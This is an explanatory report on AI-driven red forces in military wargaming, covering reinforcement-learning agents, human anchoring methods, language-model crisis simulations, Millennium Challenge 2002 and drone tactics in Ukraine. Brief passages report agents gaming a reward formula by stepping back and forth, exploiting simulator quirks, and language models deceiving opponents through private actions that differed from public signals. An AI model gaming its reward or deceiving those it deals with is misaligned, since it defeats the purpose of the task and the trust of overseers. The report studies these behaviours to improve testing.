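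Corbett thinks training settled too early on a policy that no small change could improve. The reward formula may have contributed. It rewarded only kills and getting closer to the enemy, and the three versions with the highest rewards killed nobody. Each decision that brought the squad closer added 0.002 to the reward, and each one that took it farther away subtracted 0.0008. A squad could therefore gain 0.0012 every time it stepped forward and back.

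Destroying ten enemy soldiers was worth about 9.5 in total but ended the run. With the agent's discount of 1% per decision, a victory 500 decisions away would be worth only about 0.06, while approaching steadily for those 500 decisions would be worth about 0.2. Corbett does not report whether the squads loitered, but replays of the runs would show it.

Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to be enough for planning on this timescale, and proposes starting from the leader's own plan. One candidate method trains the agent to copy the actions in the plan, but gives each action a weight of

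exp(A ÷ λ)

where A is how much better the action is than the agent's average choice, and λ controls how strongly this matters. If λ is 1, an action that is one point better than average gets a weight of 2.7, and one that is a point worse gets 0.37. The agent can thus learn more from the good parts of the plan than from the bad ones. Corbett has not yet tested this. It could make training faster, but a red force trained this way would also start from an idea that a person had already had.

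The experiment shows how hard the problem is on one computer with a short deadline, but it gives much less evidence about what a large program could find. AlphaStar learned to play a far more complicated game, though with much more training and a great deal of human data.

### People against Strategy Robot

Strategy Robot's player for Command takes a different approach from these learning agents. Tuomas Sandholm founded the company to apply the technology behind the poker program Libratus to problems such as wargames, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded it a $10 million contract, according to Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme*. Another sign of official interest in the approach is a US small-business research topic, reproduced by G2Xchange, that calls for software to compute approximate equilibria for military planning. According to the topic,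 human planners examine only a "vanishingly small fraction" of the possible courses of action.

The Marine Corps announced a public test of Strategy Robot's player in October 2026. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members, government civilians and defense contractors could apply to play against it online. The games involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups. According to the Marine Corps, the AI is not scripted and adjusts its strategy during a game. Afterward, players can discuss their decisions with a language model that has access to the game data.

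The tournament was scheduled to run from December 1, 2026, to April 1, 2027. No results were public by December 5.

A high win rate would show that the machine plays Command well, but it could have several causes. Software can give precise orders to dozens of drones without losing track of any, and it may be better than most officers at exploiting the simulator's quirks. The machine could also have the stronger side. Marine Corps University's *Road to the Commandant's Cup* describes how the university already handles this in tournaments between people: opponents play two games at the same time, with the sides reversed in the second. If Mindgame did the same, the organizers could separate the machine's skill from the advantages of its fleet.

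To find out whether the machine uses unfamiliar tactics, the organizers would need to compare its games with games between people in the same scenarios. Experienced officers could watch replays without knowing who was playing and mark anything they had not seen before. The organizers could then repeat the most successful of those tactics in a second simulator.

The tournament lasts four months, which gives people time to study the machine and share what they learn. If its win rate falls once players have seen a tactic, it was relying partly on surprise. If the rate doesn't fall, the tactic is probably sound within the game, provided that the developers don't update the software between rounds. Reliably detecting a drop from 80% to 60% would take about 80 games before players have seen the tactic and 80 after.

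People may also find a simple trick that beats the machine player, as the cyclic attack beat KataGo, and the prizes give them a reason to look for one. This would matter to anyone who plans to use it as a red force, because an autonomous system trained or tested against it could learn to win the same way.

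## How machine opponents compare with human ones

A machine player could win most of its games in the Mindgame tournament and still play nothing like a human enemy. It could resemble a human by making the same moves, making the same mistakes, choosing from the same range of plans, or having the same effect on blue. A machine can closely match people in one of these ways and poorly in the rest.

### Four measures of human likeness

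To measure how closely a policy's moves match a person's, researchers take positions from recorded games and count how often the policy's most probable move is the one the person made. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that a chess network trained to imitate players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding a short tree search raised this to 54.3%, probably because strong players also look ahead.

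A policy can predict human moves well but still predict human mistakes poorly. People blunder in different ways, so a network that learns from thousands of players and picks the most common move leaves out most blunders. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest chess imitators seem to play better than the people they imitate for this reason. A direct measure would be how often the policy makes the same mistake in positions where a person made a serious one.

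**Range of plans.** Suppose that human commanders attack from the north half the time, from the center 30% of the time and from the south 20%. A machine that always attacks from the north predicts their choice half the time. So does a machine that uses all three routes in the human proportions, because its most probable route is also the north. To separate the two, researchers compare whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between distributions P and Q is

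D(P‖Q) = sum of P(a) × ln[P(a) ÷ Q(a)] over all actions a

It is zero when P and Q match. The Jensen-Shannon distance compares each distribution with their average, M:

distance = √[½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)]

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.83 for distributions that don't overlap. The machine that copies the human proportions scores 0, and the one that always attacks from the north scores 0.46. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance to compare language models with one another.

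**Effect on blue.** An opponent's effect on blue matters most to a tester. To measure it, the tester can have experienced officers and the machine attack the same blue, then compare the weaknesses they find. Suppose the officers find eight weaknesses and the machine finds ten, with five in common. The machine has found five of the officers' eight, or 63%. Because it missed the other three, its failure to win would not be good evidence that blue is safe. A machine could score well on this measure and still move in ways that no person would.

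Asking players for their impressions is easier, but testers learn less from it. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of opponent. Nine said the most humanlike was the one in which a language model made the plans and a policy trained by reinforcement learning carried them out. But the players rated none of the three above neutral for human likeness. The opponent they favored also won 25.6% of its games, compared with 13.3% for a scripted opponent and 1.1% for reinforcement learning alone, so some players may have mistaken skill for human likeness.

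### How human anchoring works

Human anchoring builds the first of these measures into training or search. Designers first train a policy, τ, to imitate recorded human play. They then look for a policy, π, that maximizes

(expected reward of π) − λ × D(π‖τ)

The weight λ sets the price of departing from human habits. If each move a has a fixed value Q(a), the best policy has a simple form:

π(a) = τ(a) × exp(Q(a) ÷ λ) ÷ [sum of τ(b) × exp(Q(b) ÷ λ) over all moves b]

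Suppose red can attack in three ways, each valued by the share of possible damage it does in the simulator. People almost never choose the third, in which drones fly just above the ground.

| Attack | Value | People | Low weight, λ = 0.05 | High weight, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massed | 0.40 | 70% | 2% | 65% |
| Staggered | 0.50 | 29% | 7% | 33% |
| Low approach | 0.80 | 1% | 91% | 2% |
| Average damage | | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

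At the low weight of 0.05, the low approach scores exp(0.4 ÷ 0.05), or about 2,981, times as high as the massed attack before human habits are included. Multiplying by how often people choose each attack gives 29.8 for the low approach, 2.1 for the staggered attack and 0.7 for the massed attack, so red chooses the low approach 91% of the time. At the high weight of 0.5, the 2,981 falls to exp(0.4 ÷ 0.5), or about 2.2, and red plays almost as people do.

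Which weight is better depends on why the low approach scores so well. The high weight helps if the simulator understates how far radar can detect drones near the ground, because it discourages red from exploiting that error. But if real radar also misses low drones, the high weight hides a real weakness in blue. The formula treats both cases alike. If τ gives an attack a probability of exactly zero because people have never used it, red won't try it, however large the reward.

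### piKL, Diplodocus and Cicero

Researchers developed this method largely for Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe and write their orders at the same time. Players need to cooperate to succeed, but in the "no-press" version they cannot talk and have to show their intentions through their moves. An agent that learns only from copies of itself may settle on signals that no human player would recognize. One such agent, DORA, became superhuman at a two-player version but played badly with people in the full seven-player game. It predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

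Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, applies the anchor while the agent plans each turn. With λ at 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker anchor, at λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than unanchored search and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the anchor to self-play training with an agent called Diplodocus. The agent modelled other players as differing in λ, with some following human habits closely and others pursuing reward more freely. It played with a low λ itself. In a tournament of 200 games, 62 people faced four agents. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was.

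| Agent | Use of human play in training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchored, with λ of 0.01 and 0.1 | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchored, with λ of 0.0001 and 0.1 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned to beat imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

An equal share would be 14.3%. The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the results clearly separate the Diplodocus agents from DORA but not from BRBot or the best human players. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with.

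Meta's Cicero (2022) added a language model so that the agent could negotiate in the full game of Diplomacy. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes its play as human-level. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) varied λ, the weight that keeps an agent's play close to human play, to model people of different skill in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Designers could similarly use one set of recordings of human play to make both a novice and an expert red force.

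These successes are weaker evidence for anchoring a lone attacker. An agent has to fit in with people to win at Diplomacy, but a red force with no allies does not, and self-play has produced very strong agents in two-player zero-sum games without human data. Anchoring would still make that red force more humanlike, but would probably also make it weaker.

### An adversary that has to stay sensible

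Anchoring requires recordings of people. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025; partly funded by DARPA) describes a way to keep an adversary sensible without them. The work is motivated by games where the players share some interests, because an adversary rewarded only for hurting its victim may wreck such a game for both players.

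Suppose two partners, a victim and an adversary, each choose left or right and earn 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't. The adversary can also quit, in which case both lose 1 point. A victim that always goes left has an obvious flaw, but an adversary whose only objective is to lower the victim's score will quit. The victim learns nothing from this, because it loses 1 point whatever it does.

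Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that a partner might follow. This rules out quitting, which is never the best choice with any partner, but allows going right, which is the best choice with a partner who also goes right. The adversary therefore goes right and the victim scores 0. The victim can improve by learning to go right half the time, which earns 0.5 points on average with any sensible partner.

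The training method, rational policy gradient, enforces this rule with an extra agent called a manipulator:

1. The adversary trains only to do well in games with its manipulator, so it always learns to be a good partner for someone.
2. The manipulator calculates how its own behavior will change the adversary's next training steps.
3. It adjusts that behavior so that the updated adversary does more harm to the victim.
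4. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the adversary.

In Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a cramped kitchen, a pair trained by self-play scored 240. When one of these cooks was partnered with the new adversary, the score fell to 4.6, because the cook relied on both players circling each other clockwise and the adversary went counterclockwise. A human partner could easily expose this flaw. Two older methods for finding different styles of play produced cooks that scored 240 and 220 with their own partners but only about 1 or 2 with each other. These mixed pairs scored low because the cooks blocked the plate dispenser, not because their styles were truly different. Under the rationality rule, the mixed pairs also scored 240, so this kitchen has little room for truly different styles.

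In a second game, partners who couldn't see each other had to collect coins of the same color. A victim trained by self-play scored 0.98 in training but 0.16 against an attack that searched for partners that some other agent did well with. A victim trained with the new method fell only from 0.93 to 0.84.

The rule has no effect in a zero-sum game, because an opponent that minimizes the victim's reward also maximizes its own, so its policy is a best response to the victim. The fallen blocker and the Go adversaries would both pass. But the rule could help when red has goals of its own. For example, if red's reward falls with each drone it loses, sacrificing 49 drones to land one small charge is unlikely to be its best plan against any blue, so the rule would probably exclude it. A plan that makes sense only against a very foolish blue would still pass, so testers might limit the comparison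 to defenses that an enemy could plausibly expect.

### Doctrine as an anchor

Militaries seldom have recordings of the enemy they want to model. They can instead build the anchor from the enemy's written doctrine on how it fights, or from officers who play the enemy in exercises. Past crises are another source. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) uses the International Crisis Behavior dataset to compare language models' actions with those of states in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015.

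All of these data sources are small or indirect, whereas each of the chess imitators learned from roughly 10 million games. If none of 30 recorded enemy raids used decoys, the enemy could still use them in up to about 10% of raids, at the 95% confidence level. An anchor fitted to those records would put the figure near zero. Officers who play the enemy can supply more games, but they may bring their own side's habits.

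Published doctrine can also mislead. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that states publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on rivals believing their threats. The private discussions in which officials doubt those threats rarely become public. A red force based on the public record would therefore behave the way the enemy wants others to believe it would behave.

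The greater drawback of anchoring a machine opponent to human play is that the opponent becomes less surprising. An anchor to human Go games, for example, would have steered the search away from the cyclic attack on KataGo. Garinet and Murphy regard standardized training as indispensable for officers but want exercises to go beyond it, since real opponents try to do what doctrine does not cover.

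Testers can use more than one weight. In the three-attack example, average damage is 0.44 when λ is 0.5, 0.55 when it is 0.1 and 0.77 when it is 0.05. From all three figures, a commander could see how far an enemy would have to depart from its usual methods to do serious damage to blue.

### Language models beside human experts

Large language models are another source of humanlike behavior, since they are trained on enormous amounts of human writing. The most direct comparison with experts is Lamparth and colleagues' wargame, in which 214 people with national security backgrounds, divided into 48 teams, advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon against Chinese militia boats, then responded after it misfired and caused casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated the same teams in 80 games.

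GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates that were not statistically significantly different from the human teams'. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts tend to overstate the similarity, because with samples of this size, a difference of less than about 18 percentage points would often go undetected for an action that half the teams chose. The models also differed from people in consistent ways, such as choosing "Hold fire unless fired upon" more often.

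The models did worst on variety. Their simulated teammates rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the actions chosen. If a tester had asked these models for a cautious enemy and then a reckless one, both might have behaved the same way. The models are now several generations old, but newer ones may not be more varied. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), earlier research finds that language models resemble people in aggregate and become more deterministic as they get more capable. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions would fail to capture how weird people are.

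More recent studies have tested newer models, but without human players. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crisis games against one another and themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action. The two could differ, and the models used this to deceive their opponents. They never chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the violence. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. A tester who used only one of these kinds of game would have badly misjudged both models as opponents.

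### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie report that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had already found escalation in all five models they tested. Panda and Reddie blame the training text, which contains far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. Payne suggests that training on human feedback also contributes, which they consider reasonable.

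League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the games causes escalation. In their own wargame, two nuclear-armed states repeatedly found ways out of a border crisis, even after Red received new tactical weapons. Nuclear use began only when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times. Their players wrote moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, so the comparison with Payne's games does not isolate the cause. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of a single model in one scenario, varying whether the players set their own goals and whether they choose from a menu.

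Other results suggest that both explanations are partly right. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model. Telling the model, in fewer than 50 words, to consider ways to de-escalate cut its average escalation score by 57%. Making its word choices less random cut the score by 48%. The same model can therefore be a mild or a violent opponent, depending on how a tester sets it up.

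Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varying the country in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Adding sentences about threats to the state's survival and possible nuclear strikes raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. The large effect of a country's name suggests that the models draw on what people have written about that country, although some of the difference may reflect real strategy.

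In the same study, actual nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers to the escalation scenarios. The contrast with Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because one figure counts single answers and the other counts whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, it would occur in nearly half of such games:

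1 − 0.98³² = 0.48

Game design could explain much of the rest. All of Payne's games had a winner, whereas RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes model simulations that mostly ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining, with nuclear use usually limited.

### Imitating text instead of winning battles

A language model learns first to predict text and then, in most cases, to give answers that people prefer. Neither step rewards it for winning a simulated battle. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested models in a game whose rules made launching the best move, and varied only the language of the problem. An agent that maximized the game's score would launch in every language, but according to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

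A machine opponent can also imitate history instead of responding to the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A red force that behaved this way would repeat famous attacks even when blue's position made them pointless. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists a "failure of strategic imagination" among the dangers of wargames run by language models, and argues that nobody should base plans on such games without an auditable safety case.

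Repeating a game many times gives a better estimate of how often a model chooses each action, but not of how often an enemy would. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. To estimate how often an enemy would choose each action, testers need human answers to the same questions, which this study did not collect.

Language models have one advantage as red. A model that has never practiced in a simulator can't have learned the simulator's errors, so its plans are less likely to depend on them. But without that practice, it may produce plans that sound convincing and still fail badly. Designers can score the model's plans in simulated fights and let it revise them after each one, as Masukawa and colleagues did with their cyberattacker. The model then becomes part of a search, however, and will tend to find simulator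 artifacts as other searches do.

One sensible approach is to have a language model propose many different plans and goals for red, then use an evolutionary search or a learned policy to work out the details. Testers could keep the original plans alongside the improved ones to see whether a plan already beats blue before the search changes it. If only the improved version wins, they can examine what the search changed.

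## Adversaries who change the rules of the contest

A tester can score a plan from a language model, or from any learned or search-based red force, only if the simulator can represent the plan. One can argue from this that such opponents can't reproduce the most dangerous enemies, who win by doing something the test's designers left out. A famous American exercise and the war in Ukraine offer ways to check this argument.

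### The missing-move argument

The argument has six steps:

1. A simulator allows red a set of moves, A, and computes what each move does.
2. A red plan is a sequence of moves from A.
3. An optimizer looks for the plan with the highest score.
4. A plan that uses a move outside A is not among the candidates, so the optimizer can never choose it, however long it runs.
5. The most dangerous enemies win with moves outside A.
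6. Therefore, an optimizer can't reproduce the most dangerous enemies.

Steps 1 to 4 follow from what an optimizer is. If m is a missing move and blue stays the same, then

red's best score with A ≤ red's best score with A and m

because red can always ignore an extra move. Suppose that jammers stop 80% of attacking drones by cutting their radio links, and that guns shoot down half of the rest, so 10% get through. A search that finds a perfect way around the guns raises this to 20%. But if red guides its drones by cable, the jammers do nothing, and 50% get through even with a crude plan. No amount of searching in a simulator without cables would reveal that.

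Step 5 is a claim about real enemies, so it needs evidence from real cases.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran a $250 million exercise, set in 2007, between an American blue force and a red state in the Persian Gulf. It combined computer simulation with live troops. Zenko (2015) reports in *Millennium Challenge* that 350 people played blue and 90 played red.

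Red's commander, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, knew that blue could intercept electronic messages. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) describes how he sent the most sensitive orders by courier and signaled to aircraft with lights from control towers. Red also rehearsed its air attack over land, with about two thirds of the planned aircraft, and saw no reaction from blue. When blue issued an ultimatum, Van Riper expected an invasion and struck first.

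According to Zenko, missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft overwhelmed blue's defenses while speedboats full of explosives attacked. Blue lost 19 ships, including its aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes. The speedboats probably mattered less than his account suggests, because Van Riper's report lists small boats among several weapons that had "minimal effects" in the exercise.

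Errors in the simulation may have increased the losses. *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (Kernan and Cash, 2002) gives the official account. Kernan, who headed the command, said that the live ships had to train in sea lanes near the coast and that the simulation moved its fleet to match, although the Navy would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. The simulated ships' self-defense systems had also begun firing at civilian traffic, so the staff switched them off.

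Van Riper's report describes a different error, in which the linked computer models did not let some of blue's missiles shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer assessing the damage removed every hit by an air-launched missile and found that blue would have lost only one fewer ship. That error hardly affected the result, but the two Kernan described could have affected it much more. Neither account mentions a rerun with the fleet beyond the horizon and its defenses on.

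The evidence that red surprised blue is stronger than the evidence for the number of ships lost. Cash, who directed the command's experiments, said that the organizers could see the strike coming while blue's staff had "absolutely no idea", although blue's commander sensed it. The staff were using a new intelligence process that was supposed to warn them. Van Riper also quotes a mid-July blue assessment that red seemed to be practicing to make weapons from ships and aircraft arrive almost together. Blue's failure to act on that information was a weakness regardless of where the simulation placed the ships.

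### The disputed restart

The controllers who refereed the exercise restored most of the fleet. Van Riper reports that they counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, because blue needed the others to continue. Kernan explained that Congress had required live forces and that the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, Zenko defends the restart on similar grounds, saying that the live part could not have gone ahead realistically without the fleet.

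The restrictions that followed damaged the test more. For a time, only blue could start a fight at night. Zenko reports that controllers ordered red to put its air defenses in the open and forbade it to fire on blue's transport aircraft. Later, they had red script the surrender of its troops on two islands so that blue would have to attack only two others. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise.

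Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance. In its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, U.S. Joint Forces Command called the exercise its most extensive and realistic assessment of these concepts so far. But the command also acknowledged, in a passage Zenko quotes, that controllers limited red until "the end state was scripted". Restarting the simulation was a sensible way to use the remaining time, but blue's later victory is poor evidence that its methods would work against an enemy free to respond.

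The exercise also showed how a model can omit a move available to a real opponent. Controllers used a computer model to work out how blue's attacks would affect red's communications. They assumed that red would switch to cell phones and satellite phones, which blue could intercept, and abandoned that assumption only after detailed briefings on Van Riper's methods. If the model included only electronic communications, a machine-played red could not have chosen couriers or explained to anyone why it needed them.

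A game can also include a move without simulating its effects. Red used terrorist attacks to discourage neighboring states from helping blue, but controllers did not work out how most of the attacks affected blue's forces. A learning algorithm playing red would have treated these attacks as useless.

### Cables and trucks in the war in Ukraine

Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. Russian forces avoided this by connecting the two with a fiber-optic cable thinner than fishing line. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, dates the large-scale use of these drones to August 2024 in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops depended on a single supply route. The drones hit supply trucks and armored vehicles there and helped make Ukraine's position unsustainable, and its troops withdrew in March 2025.

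Ukraine then built its own cable-guided drones. By September 2026, such drones made up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). Ukraine has also begun using a fence-like device that snags and cuts the cables (Chapple, *'Smart Barbed Wire'*). Jamming is still useful because many drones depend on radio, and both sides still use it (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026, *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*).

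Some anti-tank missiles have trailed guidance wires for decades, so a simulator's designers could have included cable-guided drones before 2024 if they had thought of them.

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with small drones launched from trucks. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes more than 18 months of preparation. Ukrainian agents smuggled about 150 drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, parked near the bases. The roofs opened by remote control, and operators outside Russia flew 117 drones using Russian mobile phone networks. One of the bases is more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine, but the drones took off so close to their targets that air defenses could not react in time.

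Ukrainian intelligence says that Operation Spider's Web damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that a strike on a fifth base failed because munitions exploded on the way there.

### Three levels of novelty

These surprises differ in how far they go beyond what a simulator can represent. Some are new combinations of moves the simulator already has, which a search can find without help. Some depend on a changed parameter, such as a longer range, which a search can find once someone lets the parameter vary far enough. Others require a new kind of move or a new aim, which someone has to add before a search can use it.

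| Case | Level | What a search would need |
|---|---|---|
| Massed missile strike in Millennium Challenge | New combination | The missiles and launchers already in the simulation |
| Larger antennas on Russian drones | Changed parameter | Freedom to vary resistance to jamming |
| Couriers and light signals | New move | Orders that travel without electronics |
| First cable-guided drones | New move | A control link that jammers can't affect |
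| Hiding who controls red's forces | New aim | A reward for keeping blue uncertain |
| Truck-launched drones | Depends on the simulator | Trucks, hidden cargo and launch sites inside Russia |

The missile strike was the most damaging surprise in Millennium Challenge, but the simulation already contained everything red needed to carry it out. An optimizer with a suitable reward might well have found it. In the DSO study of a frigate guarding a troop ship, the search found simultaneous swarm attacks. The best-known example of an inventive red commander is therefore weak evidence that dangerous enemies win with moves the simulation lacks.

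Larger antennas help Russia's Shahed attack drones resist jamming. *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded drone. If a simulator kept the old figure, its red force would still plan around a weakness that the real drones no longer have.

Van Riper also tried to keep blue unsure whether red's military commander was acting for the national government. A red force rewarded only for sinking ships would have no reason to try this. Controllers restricted this strategy for the first two days because they lacked the staff to play out blue's diplomatic response.

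The level of a new move can change once the move is familiar. A simulator without cables could not represent cable-guided drones when they first appeared. After designers add a cable to the simulator, the cable's length is just a parameter. Sutea gives ranges of 30 to 40 kilometers, and *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports reels of up to 100 kilometers on sale in Russia. Putting the cable on another type of drone is then a new combination. Russia has done this with its Molniya drones, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

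The truck raid shows how much the level depends on the simulator. If every attack in the model must cross the border, launching drones beside a runway is a new move. If the model has adjustable launch sites but keeps them outside Russia, the raid only requires changing a parameter. If the model already includes trucks, drones and phone networks, the raid is a new combination of them. Even then, a search might miss it, because the long series of deliveries brings no reward until the day of the attack.

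### Replies to the argument

Human players also depend on what referees allow. Controllers rejected Van Riper's request to use chemical weapons. In a Japanese wargame before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japan lost several carriers, but the umpires canceled the losses to avoid offending senior officers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002). Japan then lost four carriers in the battle. A machine playing in either game would have received the same false results.

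Human opponents can at least argue with the referees. Van Riper used briefings to get couriers allowed in the exercise, but the same approach failed for chemical weapons. Zenko reports that when Van Riper complained about the restrictions, Kernan replied that a real enemy "would never have done what you did". A human opponent's inventiveness therefore helps a test only if someone is willing to change the rules.

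Many military surprises combine existing tools in new ways. The drones in the truck raid cost $600 to $1,000 each and used a free, open-source autopilot, according to CSIS. A search given the right components might have found a smaller version of the attack. But the famous cases don't show what share of surprises are of this kind, because people are more likely to remember the unusual ones.

A language model can propose moves in words, including moves that the simulator lacks. It could suggest using couriers without anyone having programmed them, but someone would still have to decide what happens next. *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (Turn Zero, 2026), by the wargamer James Moorhouse, argues that AI can play red and draft reasonable rulings, but that a person with authority has to decide and defend the decision when a senior player objects. The article offers one practitioner's opinion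 and no experimental evidence. A second language model could act as the judge, but it may share the first one's mistakes if both learned from similar text.

Asking a language model about cases it has read about could also make it seem more inventive than it is. A fairer test would ask a model trained only on text from before August 2024 how to attack a site protected by jammers. Testers should count useless suggestions as well as useful ones, because a model that lists 200 ideas may include a control cable by luck.

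A machine-played red force misses some moves largely because of what designers represent in the simulator and how they judge the outcome. A general lack of inventiveness is a poor explanation, since AI systems proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics in 2026. A proof checker can verify each step of a proof even when the proof introduces an object that nobody has defined before, but a combat simulator can't evaluate a weapon that it doesn't model.

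### Ways to widen the contest

The most direct remedy is for people to add moves between search runs:

1. The testers search for attacks on blue and keep a varied set of the best ones.
2. They show these to people with different kinds of experience, such as pilots, radar technicians and customs officers, and ask what else red could do if the simulator allowed it. A language model can add suggestions.
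3. They build a rough version of each promising move, with a range of possible effects instead of a single guess.
4. They search again and check whether blue's result changes across that range.

The DSO study offers some evidence that this works. Red damaged the troop ship far more often after the analysts added an attack from two directions, and the search found the lure without being given it. The study simulated only one scenario, so it shows that an added move can matter, but not how often.

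Each move added to the simulator can also introduce errors, just as rule changes in the Traveller tournament gave Eurisko new loopholes. If a cable-guided attack succeeds only when the cable never breaks, then before changing blue, testers need to measure how often real cables break.

Testers can also let red cancel one of blue's assumptions without explaining how. At Palmas's site, the assumptions might include "attacks start outside the fence" and "all four weapons work". Suppose canceling the first raises average damage from 41% to 90%, while disabling one weapon raises it only to 50%. The testers would then ask people how an enemy might launch drones from inside the fence, and one answer would be to hide them in cargo. Kujur's attacker, which removed some of its victim's legal moves, is a limited version of this. DARPA's Gamebreaker program also looked for destabilizing rule changes.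 People still have to list the assumptions, and they may overlook the one that matters most.

Testers should also record every proposed move that the simulator or the referees did not allow, and publish the list with blue's results, so that a commander who reads that blue survived every attack also learns that nobody tested a launch from inside the fence. Moorhouse considers red moves that players dismiss with "that would never happen" among the more useful products of a wargame.

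To compare these methods, testers could remove a useful move, such as using decoys, from a simulator and give the simulator to several teams without telling them what is missing. They could then count how many teams ask for the move, with and without a language model's help. This would measure how well each method finds gaps, though only for moves the testers already know.
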